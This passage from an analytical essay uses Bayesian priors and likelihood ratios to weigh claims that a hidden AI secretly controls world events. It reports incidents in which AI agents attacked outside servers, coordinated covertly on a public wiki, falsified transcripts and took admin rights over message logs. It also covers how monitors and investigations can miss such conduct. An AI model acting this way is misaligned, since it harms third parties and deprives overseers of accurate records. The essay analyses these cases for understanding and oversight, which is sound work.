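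Scientists also face theories that fit the same data, but as Boudry notes, they can choose the simpler theory or the one that leads to more discoveries, and the next experiment may rule one out. No experiment could ever rule out the aliens but not the AI. Widespread suspicion of an AI is also hardly evidence that one is in charge, because people produce conspiracy theories about major events whether or not there was a conspiracy.

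### Where the believer learned about AI

We know that AI exists and is improving fast, and we know nothing similar about aliens. This is a good reason to give an AI the largest share of that 1 percent, but someone who accepts the total version cannot use it. Most people know about AI's progress from news reports, research papers, company announcements and the programs they use. If an AI controls all of these, it may be making AI look more or less advanced than it is. If aliens control them, they may have invented the progress to divert suspicion from themselves.

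James Cameron's argument from absurdity has the same flaw. If an AI controls all the media, Cameron knows only that the AI has chosen to present the world as absurd, not that the world is absurd.

The total version therefore undermines any reason people could give for it. Suppose someone believes it because of certain reports. If it is true, the AI could have produced those reports whatever the facts were, so they are not a reason to believe anything about the facts, and the believer would have to stop trusting them. The total version could still be true, since it doesn't contradict itself.

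A careful believer could try to turn this into an argument against our sources. If the sources are reliable, then AI deceives people and falsifies records, as they report, and so the sources are not reliable. Arguments of this form can be good, because they show that an assumption defeats itself. But this one needs sources reporting that AI can falsify everything, and ours report only that some AI systems falsified some logs and that people found out.

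First-hand experience helps a little. Someone who runs a small language model on a computer with no internet connection can see that machines write fluent text, but can't learn from this who controls governments. The believer could also exempt some sources from the AI's control, such as old printed books or whatever people see for themselves. But that replaces the total version of the claim with the broad one, which investigators can test.

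### What a deception would cost

Claims about a hidden controller don't have to be so hard to test, as an idea about aliens shows. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, meaning why we see no sign of other civilisations if they are common. One answer is that they are deliberately hiding. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) classes every version of this answer as untestable and a distraction from the scientific search. One of its examples is a virtual planetarium that makes the universe look empty to us.

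The science fiction writer Stephen Baxter had already found a way to test the planetarium by asking, in *The Planetarium Hypothesis* (2001), how much energy the illusion would take. A perfect simulation has to handle about a megabyte of information for a single hydrogen atom, and handling information takes energy. Susan Stepney's notes in *Paragon* on a talk Baxter gave that April list the largest perfect simulation that each energy supply would allow.

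| Energy the deceivers control | Largest perfect simulation |
|---|---|
| That of a planet | 100 km in radius |
| That of a star | 6,000 km |
| That of a galaxy | 100 times the distance from the earth to the sun |
| That of the universe | 100 light years |

By these figures, a civilisation with the energy of a whole galaxy could deceive us as we are now, but nobody could contain a human culture that spanned about 100 light years. If our descendants spread that far and still found no inconsistencies in the world, they would know they were not in a perfect planetarium. This test would take a long time, since a ship travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light would need 10,000 years to cover that distance.

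A more recent calculation makes deception by simulation look less feasible. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, considered simulating the visible universe, the earth alone, and the earth at a low resolution that would still agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos. Even the low-resolution earth would need more energy or power than simulators could obtain in a universe like ours.

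Vazza leaves open that simulators in a universe with very different physics could simulate ours. Baxter similarly conceded in the talk that his figures would be wrong if the deceivers had faked Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. They could also save energy by simulating only what people are looking at, although this would give people more chances to detect the deception. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox VII* makes the more general objection that physics learned inside a simulation cannot refute the simulation. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), groups the planetarium hypothesis with ideas that are mostly untestable or testable only over very long times and distances.

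The idea that aliens are hiding from us has another problem, which doesn't depend on their physics. According to *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), there is no reason to assume that many civilisations would all follow the same rule of concealment. Several AIs hiding from us would also have to agree on such a rule, or one of them would have to enforce it.

A hidden AI would be bound by the physics we know, because it would run on chips in the same universe as the people it deceives. Its deception would therefore take energy. Suppose, with invented figures, that it reads and where necessary rewrites 10,000 words a day for each of eight billion people, and uses 2 joules per word. It would need about 1.9 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. That is surprisingly little, but it leaves out pictures, conversations and everything that people see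 for themselves. Investigators could look for the electricity it uses. If a believer replies that the AI has faked the power stations as well, the claim becomes as untestable as the claim that we are brains in vats.

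## Where a starting probability could come from

Nobody has checked the world's electricity use for signs of a hidden AI. Nearly all the evidence on whether one exists is that investigators, journalists and rival companies have not reported finding it, which usually changes the odds by only a modest factor. How strongly people end up believing in a hidden AI therefore depends mostly on their starting probability.

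### Why the starting point matters so much

Suppose silence halves the odds that AI secretly controls events. By Bayes' rule, someone who started at 10 percent ends at about 5.3 percent, and someone who started at 0.001 percent ends at 0.0005 percent. Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the first person still considers the claim about 10,000 times as probable as the second does.

Strong evidence would bring their estimates closer together. Suppose investigators in several countries found an AI's instructions to ministers and generals, and that such a discovery was a million times more probable if the claim was true than if it was false. The person who started at 0.001 percent would then move to about 91 percent, and the other to near certainty. Without such a discovery, the two will go on disagreeing, and they can only argue about which starting probability was right.

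They should not have started at 0. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever we multiply them by, so a person with that prior would have to dismiss even those instructions. A prior of 0 is right only for a claim that contradicts itself, and the claim that AI secretly controls events is not self-contradictory.

It is no better to start at 50 percent on the grounds that the claim is either true or false and nobody knows which. The same reasoning would also give a 50 percent chance that aliens are secretly in charge and a 50 percent chance that a secret society is. At most one of the three can be in charge, but their probabilities would add up to 150 percent. As with Huemer's car journey, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, and "true or false" is only one way to do it.

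### The record of claims about hidden rulers

One way to find a number between these extremes is to check how often similar claims have turned out to be true. In 1797 the Scottish physicist John Robison claimed that the Illuminati, a Bavarian secret society that the authorities had banned more than ten years earlier, were behind the French Revolution. Historians have found no good evidence for this. *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged text presented as the record of a Jewish plan for world domination, first appeared in Russia in 1903. In 1921 a reporter for *The Times* showed that its author had copied much of it from a French satire about Napoleon III.

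Claims of secret influence on a smaller scale have more often proved true. In March 1981 Italian police found the membership list of Propaganda Due, a secret Masonic lodge, with nearly a thousand names, including ministers, generals and the heads of the secret services. The discovery brought down the government. The lodge had real influence, but it did not run Italy. This record supports a higher starting probability for the narrow version of hidden AI rule than for the broad one.

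The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace provided a formula for turning such a record into a probability. If n similar claims have all turned out false, the probability that the next one is true is 1 / (n + 2). A hundred failed claims about hidden rulers would give just under 1 percent, and a thousand would give about 0.1 percent. But the formula treats the claims as separate cases, and many stories about hidden rulers are retellings of one another. Counting every retelling of the Illuminati story gives a much lower probability than counting the story once.

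It is also unclear which claims we should compare hidden AI rule with. *Bayesian approach*, a forum post comparing the idea that UFOs are alien craft with the idea that people will soon create AI, says that a layman would class both as "strange ideas", most of which are false. The idea about AI has since held up much better than most strange ideas. If we compare hidden AI rule with past predictions about AI that sounded like science fiction, its starting probability will be far higher than if we compare it with stories about the Illuminati.

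The record also cannot include rulers who hid successfully, and it consists almost entirely of human plots. Its most serious weakness for this purpose is that it hardly changes from year to year, so Laplace's formula would have given almost the same answer in 2014 as in 2026, although AI improved enormously in between.

### Hanson's hidden aliens

The economist Robin Hanson took a different approach in 2021, when he estimated the prior for the theory that aliens are behind the UFO sightings that are hardest to explain. He thought most people rejected the theory because it sounded crazy, and started instead from what accepted science implies. Life arose at least once, the universe is very large, and so advanced life has probably appeared elsewhere. Hanson then listed what else would have to be true:

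1. Life began around some other star and spread, probably on rocks, to the cluster of young stars in which the sun formed.
2. An advanced and long-lived civilisation arose at another star in that cluster long before ours.
3. It chose not to spread visibly through space, wanted to stop its neighbours from doing so, and came here long ago to make sure.
4. While it waits, it causes or allows the sightings, without either hiding completely or announcing itself.

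Hanson gave each of the four steps a probability of at least 10 percent if the steps before it were true. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000, which he regarded as a minimum. Other people have given the idea that aliens visit the earth a starting probability as low as 1 in a billion.

Hanson thought evidence should be considered even when the prior is small. The odds that one randomly chosen person will try to kill another in a given hour are below one in a trillion, but courts still listen to witnesses and sometimes convict. People who believe in hidden AI rule, however, usually lack both the witnesses that courts have and the sightings that Hanson had to explain.

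Many readers objected to Hanson's fourth step because they could not think of a goal that such half-hiding would serve. Hanson replied that human societies also do things that serve none of their goals, so we cannot confidently predict what aliens would do. One reader answered that having no idea is a reason to move towards 50 percent on a yes-or-no question, but towards a very low number for a question about one particular behaviour out of a huge range. This objection also applies to the claim that an AI secretly steers wars and elections, since that is only one of many things an AI might do.

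Four steps at 10 percent each give 1 in 10,000 whatever the story is about. The estimate is only as good as the reasons for each 10 percent, and Hanson could offer few reasons for his figures on the behaviour of aliens. An AI is easier to study than aliens are. People would have had to build it, probably within the last few years and with chips from a handful of manufacturers, and researchers regularly test the AI systems most like it.

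### A chain of conditions

The same method works for the broad version of hidden AI rule. If A, B, C and D are four things that all have to be true, then:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Condition | Probability if the conditions above it are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| An AI exists that could steer major world events unseen | 2% | 2% |
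| It seeks power | 30% | 0.6% |
| It has escaped human oversight | 30% | 0.18% |
| It already controls major institutions | 10% | 0.018% |

The result is 0.018 percent, or about 1 in 5,600. If we raise the probability that a capable AI exists from 2 to 20 percent and change nothing else, the result also rises tenfold, to 0.18 percent, or about 1 in 560.

Nobody has measured the other three probabilities. Money and computing power would help an AI with almost any aim, which is a reason to expect it to seek power, but an AI whose only aim is to finish its current task may have no reason to control a government. If each of the four numbers could be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from about 1 in 450,000 to about 1 in 70. The errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction, but the 8 in 0.018 is still not reliable.

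The narrow version needs a different chain of conditions. Its probability should be much higher, because it does not require control of major institutions and far less ability would be enough. The total version adds the condition that the AI controls all the evidence. If that had a 1 percent chance of being true given all the other conditions, the probability would fall to about 1 in 560,000.

### Whether long chains come out too low

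Some forecasters distrust multiplying probabilities in this way. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave Trump about an even chance at each stage and arrived at an overall chance of 2 percent. Trump won the nomination the following year. Yudkowsky uses the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and ends up with a probability that is far too low.

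The multiplication is correct, so any mistake must be in the numbers or the list of stages. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky says the most important mistake is forgetting that each probability must assume all the earlier stages have happened. After winning most of the primaries, Trump would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was assessing in August 2015, with better chances at the party convention.

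People are also reluctant to use high probabilities. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 percent chance of the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this implies roughly an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of then getting through the convention. Either figure might have looked overconfident alone, but anyone who refuses to use such figures can make almost any event look improbable by adding stages. Arguments that multiply stages this way are especially persuasive to people who know about the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts.

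*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) makes the same complaint about estimates of a future AI takeover, arguing that estimating in stages makes them systematically too low. Its author is about 75 percent confident that the post's claims are largely correct.

The complaint partly applies to the chain for hidden AI rule. Suppose we learned that an AI able to steer world events existed, wanted power and had escaped. We would have been badly wrong about how advanced AI is and how well companies guard it, so it would be odd to remain 90 percent confident that it did not yet control any major institutions. Raising each of the last three probabilities to 50 percent gives a result of 0.25 percent, about fourteen times the original figure.

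The chain may also leave out some routes. For example, an AI might control events without ever escaping oversight, because the people overseeing it trust it and do what it recommends. If three other routes were each as probable as the original one, and no two of the four could both be true, the total probability would be 0.072 percent.

But none of these corrections can raise the result above 2 percent, because the claim cannot be more probable than the existence of a capable AI. The 2 percent is therefore more important than the other numbers in the chain, and researchers also have the most evidence about it.

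### Counting silence only once

A different mistake, counting the same evidence twice, can make the result too low even when the chain is complete. Suppose someone first gives an escaped AI of this kind a 40 percent chance of controlling major institutions by now, then lowers that to 10 percent because somebody would probably have noticed. The chain now gives 0.018 percent instead of 0.072 percent, and this lower figure already accounts for the fact that nobody has found a hidden AI. If they treat 0.018 percent as their prior and divide it by four again for the same reason, they will get 0.0045 percent.

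They can avoid this by counting the silence only once, either within the four numbers or afterwards. Believers need to be equally careful. A report of an AI that hid its activity may be a reason to raise the probability that a capable AI would seek power or escape, but someone who has raised it for that reason can't count the same report again as new evidence.

### What AI systems can do at present

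A good starting point for the probability that a capable AI exists is the length of task that AI systems can complete without help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

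This is fast progress, but steering a war would take much more than 27 hours of work. If the trend continued, time horizons would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, in the autumn of 2028, after a little more than six doublings. A success rate of one half is also much too low for an AI that has to stay hidden, because it would complete ten such tasks in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

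METR's tasks are mostly in software and have answers that evaluators can check, whereas political influence depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at such tasks too, but these results suggest a model could be an excellent programmer and still be unable to manage a government.

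Companies use their strongest systems internally before they release them, if they release them at all, so public models don't show everything AI can do. On METR's trend, a secret model a year ahead of the public ones would have a time horizon about ten times as long, or nearly seven working weeks. It would be formidable, but still far from able to run the world.

Outsiders have had some access to unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let evaluators use their most capable internal models to assess whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against security measures and monitoring. The difference between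 a small rogue deployment and a highly robust one is close to the difference between the narrow and broad versions of the claim. METR also expected that within months models could make such deployments substantially more robust. Any of the companies could have withdrawn from the exercise without the public knowing, and outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company had a stronger model.

Later evaluations have been less able to rule out abilities in the strongest models. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. On an open-ended research task, however, the model judged poorly what to measure and which information mattered. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

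### A reassurance that depends on weakness

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are not dangerous. Its first claim about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which is one reason not to put the probability that a capable AI exists at zero, however reassuring the test results are.

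*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's opinion of this case. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

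An AI that already steered world events would be a catastrophe of the kind METR was considering, so METR's opinion is evidence against the broad version, at least for Anthropic's models. Within the chain, it is a reason to assign a low probability to a capable AI existing. It is much weaker evidence that such an AI would not seek power, or that people would keep it under control.

A low probability might stay low as models improve if it rests on good training or strong safeguards, but it will not if it rests on models being weak, because AI companies are working hard to make them stronger.

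### Why the prior needs a date

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the models in use in the summer of 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Forecasts have moved much further. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 percent. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers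 will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate behind these forecasts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Companies keep such secrets whether or not there is a hidden AI, although a believer might find the removal suspicious. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low,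 but thinks the models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning.

Suppose someone takes 50 percent, the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give, as the probability that AI will surpass top experts by January 2028. Suppose they also think there is a 40 percent chance that such an AI could steer world events unseen, which is harder than surpassing experts one task at a time. Their probability that a capable AI exists would then be 20 percent in January 2028, and the chain would give 0.18 percent instead of 0.018 percent, even if nobody had found any sign of a hidden AI in the meantime.

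The other probabilities in the chain will also change. A more capable AI may escape oversight more easily, unless oversight improves as quickly. The chance that it already controls major institutions also depends on how long it has existed, since an AI that finished training last week has had little time to gain control of them.

The same reasoning makes the prior lower for earlier years. Benjamin Fulford wrote about sentient bank computers in 2014. If we put the chance that a capable AI existed then at one in a million and leave the rest of the chain unchanged, the probability of the broad version is about 1 in 110 million. James Cameron's suspicion of December 2022 deserves a higher probability than that, but a much lower one than the same suspicion would in 2028. If investigators discovered in 2029 that an AI had been steering governments for a year, Cameron would still have been wrong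 in 2022.

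## Observations that would count for or against the claim

A starting probability can still change a lot if someone observes something that is much more probable with a hidden AI than without one. No observation can do this for the total version of the claim, because that version fits every observation equally well. The narrow and broad versions make some observations more probable than others, though they often differ in which ones.

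### What the narrow and broad versions predict

The likelihood ratios in this table are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Observation | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Computing jobs or payments at one company that nobody there can explain | 3 | 1.1 |
| A large gap between the world's AI chips and their known uses, after investigators have ruled out theft and secret human projects | 20 | 50 |
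| One insider's story, without documents | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| An AI's secret instructions to officials, in records that rival governments hold and have checked | 1,000 or more | 1,000 or more |
| Decisions in many countries that favour an aim somebody named beforehand and no known group shares | 2 | 20 |
| A rival's AI finds another AI influencing decisions without its owners' knowledge, and people confirm it | Settles it | 2 |
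| A laboratory shuts down or retrains its strongest model without trouble | About 1 | 0.5 |

Unexplained computing jobs usually have an ordinary cause, such as a thief mining cryptocurrency or an employee running a private project. They become stronger evidence for the claim as auditors rule these causes out. The broad version of the claim probably requires far more computing power, which should make it easier to check. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the strongest models need massive data centres just to run and that very little of the world's infrastructure could host them. Investigators would therefore have a fairly short list of buildings to visit. But if the AI runs where its owners expect it to, they can account for every chip, and investigators would have to look closely at the work the chips are doing to find anything odd.

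People claim inside knowledge of secret rulers whether or not such rulers exist, so one insider's story barely changes the odds that the claim is true. Records are better evidence, especially when organisations that distrust one another hold them. If an AI had sent instructions to officials in Washington, Beijing and Brussels, each government could check its own copies, and a forger would have had to plant fakes in all three archives.

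The broad version also implies that events tend to favour the AI's aims, but such a pattern is strong evidence only if somebody names the aim before looking at the decisions. Suppose each of ten decisions is equally likely to go for or against an aim if nobody is steering them. The probability that all ten favour an aim named in advance is then 1 in 1,024. But someone who looks at the decisions first and then tries 10,000 possible aims can expect about ten to fit perfectly by chance.

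AI systems may also expose one another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. The attacking agents did not expose one another. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website about the case, quotes three agents that considered warning a human, but adds that METR found no evidence that any of the roughly 1,200 agents involved tried to do so.

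A discovery that confirmed the narrow version would do less for the broad one. The broad version (B) implies the narrow version (N), so:

P(B | N) = P(B) / P(N)

Someone who had given the narrow version a 50 percent chance would double their credence in the broad version. Someone who had given the narrow version only 5 percent would multiply their credence in the broad version by twenty, but that would raise a credence of 0.018 percent to only 0.36 percent. The details of the case could lower it again, for instance if the AI turned out to have been cheating on a test.

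An AI that steered world events would have a strong reason to stop people from retraining it, since retraining could change its aims. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), OpenAI deactivated and quarantined the model behind 95 percent of the agents after the July attack and announced a brief pause in training. This is evidence against the idea that the model was secretly in charge. It is only moderate evidence against the broader claim that some AI secretly controls events, because that AI could be elsewhere or could tolerate a short pause to avoid attention. It would be stronger evidence if several companies retrained all their strongest models without interference.

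### Evidence that counts for little

People sometimes post conversations in which a chatbot "confesses" to ruling the world. Chatbots are trained on human texts, including many stories about machines taking over, and they tend to follow the user's lead, so they will sometimes produce such confessions whether or not an AI is in charge. An AI that had hidden successfully for years would also be unlikely to admit it to a stranger. The likelihood ratio for a confession is therefore about 1 or a little lower, and a denial is equally weak evidence.

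What a model writes about its own conduct is a poor guide even in careful experiments. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. A chatbot's confession becomes useful if it contains a detail that investigators can check and the chatbot could not have guessed, such as the number of a secret bank account, whose existence would then be the evidence.

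Events that benefit AI companies, such as a government approving a data centre or dropping a safety law, are weak evidence that an AI is secretly in control, because the companies' shareholders and lobbyists want the same things. Events that served an AI at the companies' expense would be stronger evidence, for example if several rival firms were all paying to keep an obsolete model running and none of their managers could explain why.

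Coincidences have the same weakness as aims picked after the event. Thousands of things make the news every month, so some are bound to line up by chance.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Three incidents from the summer of 2026 are better evidence, at least about how quickly people notice AI systems acting without permission. In each, the agents were trying to complete a task people had set, so none involved an AI known to have its own agenda. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, told reporters that the attack on Hugging Face was due to negligence, not a super-capable AI going rogue.

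That attack grew out of a test of hacking skills at OpenAI and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed within days and published its disclosure on 16 July, before it knew whose AI was responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, points out that the disclosure described the model as "still not known". Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face also went to the police before it found out whose model it was.

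OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), an internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, staff found evidence against OpenAI's own agents the next day, and the company told the public on 21 July.

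OpenAI had missed several earlier chances. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June another team followed an automated warning to related activity. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) adds that staff decided they did not need to stop the run. In early July one of the company's servers failed under the load from the agents, the kind of unexplained computing use that the narrow version of the claim predicts. Staff opened a security incident and rebuilt the server. People at OpenAI therefore had seen traces for about eight weeks before anyone understood them. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, but it had disabled some safeguards for the test.

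Some of what happened may never be known. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, in small experiments that were easy to spot.

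The investigators could not rule out that agents had also erased messages or edited logs without leaving a trace. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the messages by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the beginnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

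In the wiki incident, a volunteer moderator saw traces of the agents' activity about three months before the public heard of it. On 24 May OpenAI's agents, which had a harmless web-search task, began posting on a German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in a decade. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a short burst in early July. The public learned of this on 4 September, when Von Arx and colleagues published their discovery of about 18,000 posts.

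OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used the wiki to coordinate, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). The researchers could read the agents' posts but not their private reasoning, which only OpenAI holds. They infer from the timing of the visits that OpenAI had known since June. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees and criticises the company for keeping the wiki out of the METR and Redwood inquiry. If that inference is right, people, not the AI, kept this secret for more than two months.

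The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was the quickest to detect its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten involved Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

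In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the person in charge of the project rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI caught the agents through its general monitoring system, since nobody had built one to watch this test as it ran.

Something close to the narrow version of the claim was true for part of July 2026, when AI agents were acting without their owner's knowledge. However, there is no sign that they influenced any important decision.

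### The cases nobody has found

We know of these incidents only because somebody found them, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of such cases people find. They also make detection look faster than it is. A case from that summer that takes two years to find would still have been unknown in December 2026, so the recorded delays are all short. The agents that people caught may also have been clumsier than any that went undetected.

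There are signs of other cases. On the day the wiki story broke, Willison mentioned hints that agents had used many other wikis. AISI is checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

Investigators could estimate how many AI incidents remain undetected by using a method biologists use to estimate fish populations. Biologists mark the fish in one catch, release them and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 12 AI incidents, another team working independently finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60 percent of all incidents. The total would then be about 12 / 0.6 = 20, and since the teams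 found 16 between them, about four remain undetected. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of incident.

Wijk and colleagues give a reason to doubt that agents had secretly tampered with the records on a much larger scale. They admit that very skilful tampering might leave no trace in the transcripts. But they saw only crude experiments, and if agents could hide their tampering completely, they would expect to have also seen some attempts of intermediate skill. The same reasoning applies to the broad version of the claim. Before any AI could steer several governments unnoticed, we would expect people to have caught others trying to steer a ministry, or even a town council. This argument is weaker if AI abilities improve in sudden jumps, or if the most capable AI keeps the clumsier ones from trying.

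The selection effect also makes the narrow version harder to rule out than the broad one. Agents that posted on a nearly abandoned wiki went unnoticed by the public for more than three months, whereas an attack on a company drew attention within days. An AI that steered wars would affect millions of people, and many of them would want to know who was responsible.

### When several sources share a blind spot

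Suppose five sources, such as auditors, electricity companies, a rival laboratory, a foreign intelligence service and the press, could reveal a hidden AI. If the AI exists, each has a 50 percent chance of revealing it, independently of the others. The probability that all five stay silent is then (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. If none of them would report a hidden AI that didn't exist, their silence would lower a 1 percent belief in the claim to about 0.03 percent.

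Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that something blocks all five sources together, and that otherwise they work as before. Then:

P(silence | hidden AI) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/32 ≈ 0.32

If the AI exists, silence is now about ten times as probable as before, and the same person would end up about 0.32 percent confident that it does. Adding five more sources with the same blind spot would hardly help, because the probability of silence would still be at least 0.3. Reducing the chance of a shared block from 30 to 5 percent would lower that probability to about 0.08. Investigators therefore gain more from adding one source that works differently than from adding many similar ones.

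The inquiry at OpenAI may have had a blind spot of this kind, because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not notice it lying but were not confident that they would have. Jackson and Ford report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Auditors, journalists and rival laboratories would not be independent sources either if they all used the same model to sift their documents, or if they all relied on data that one company had chosen to release. The wiki moderator, by contrast, saw the strange posts without any AI company's help.

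A believer may reasonably argue that a lack of reports proves little because investigators share a blind spot, but should say what the blind spot is. For example, if the suspicion is that one model misleads everybody, investigators can repeat the analysis with another developer's model or have people read a random sample of the transcripts. If the believer says only that the AI might somehow be blocking everyone, investigators have nothing to test.

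### The November outages

In the seven days from 11 to 17 November 2026, seven large organisations had outages. Some people blamed AI, and the US secretary of homeland security repeated the idea on television. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, mentions a spree of panic buying. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations:

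| Date | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | An outage in its own system |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
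| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance |

Microsoft said that AI agents had not caused its outage, and the government saw "zero" indication that the latest outages were connected or deliberate. AI did play an indirect part at the NSA. The director of national intelligence said that NSA systems had failed to restart after staff installed urgent patches for security flaws that AI had helped to find. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, accepts that the outages were not attacks but finds that more worrying than if they had been.

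These explanations come from the organisations themselves, and a company might rather admit to a bug than to a break-in. But if the outages had the same hidden cause, seven organisations would have had to miss it or hide it. Even if some of the explanations were wrong, the outages would be poor evidence for the broad version of the claim, because an AI that wanted to stay hidden would have had good reason to prevent a week of outages in which a cabinet member went on television and blamed AI.

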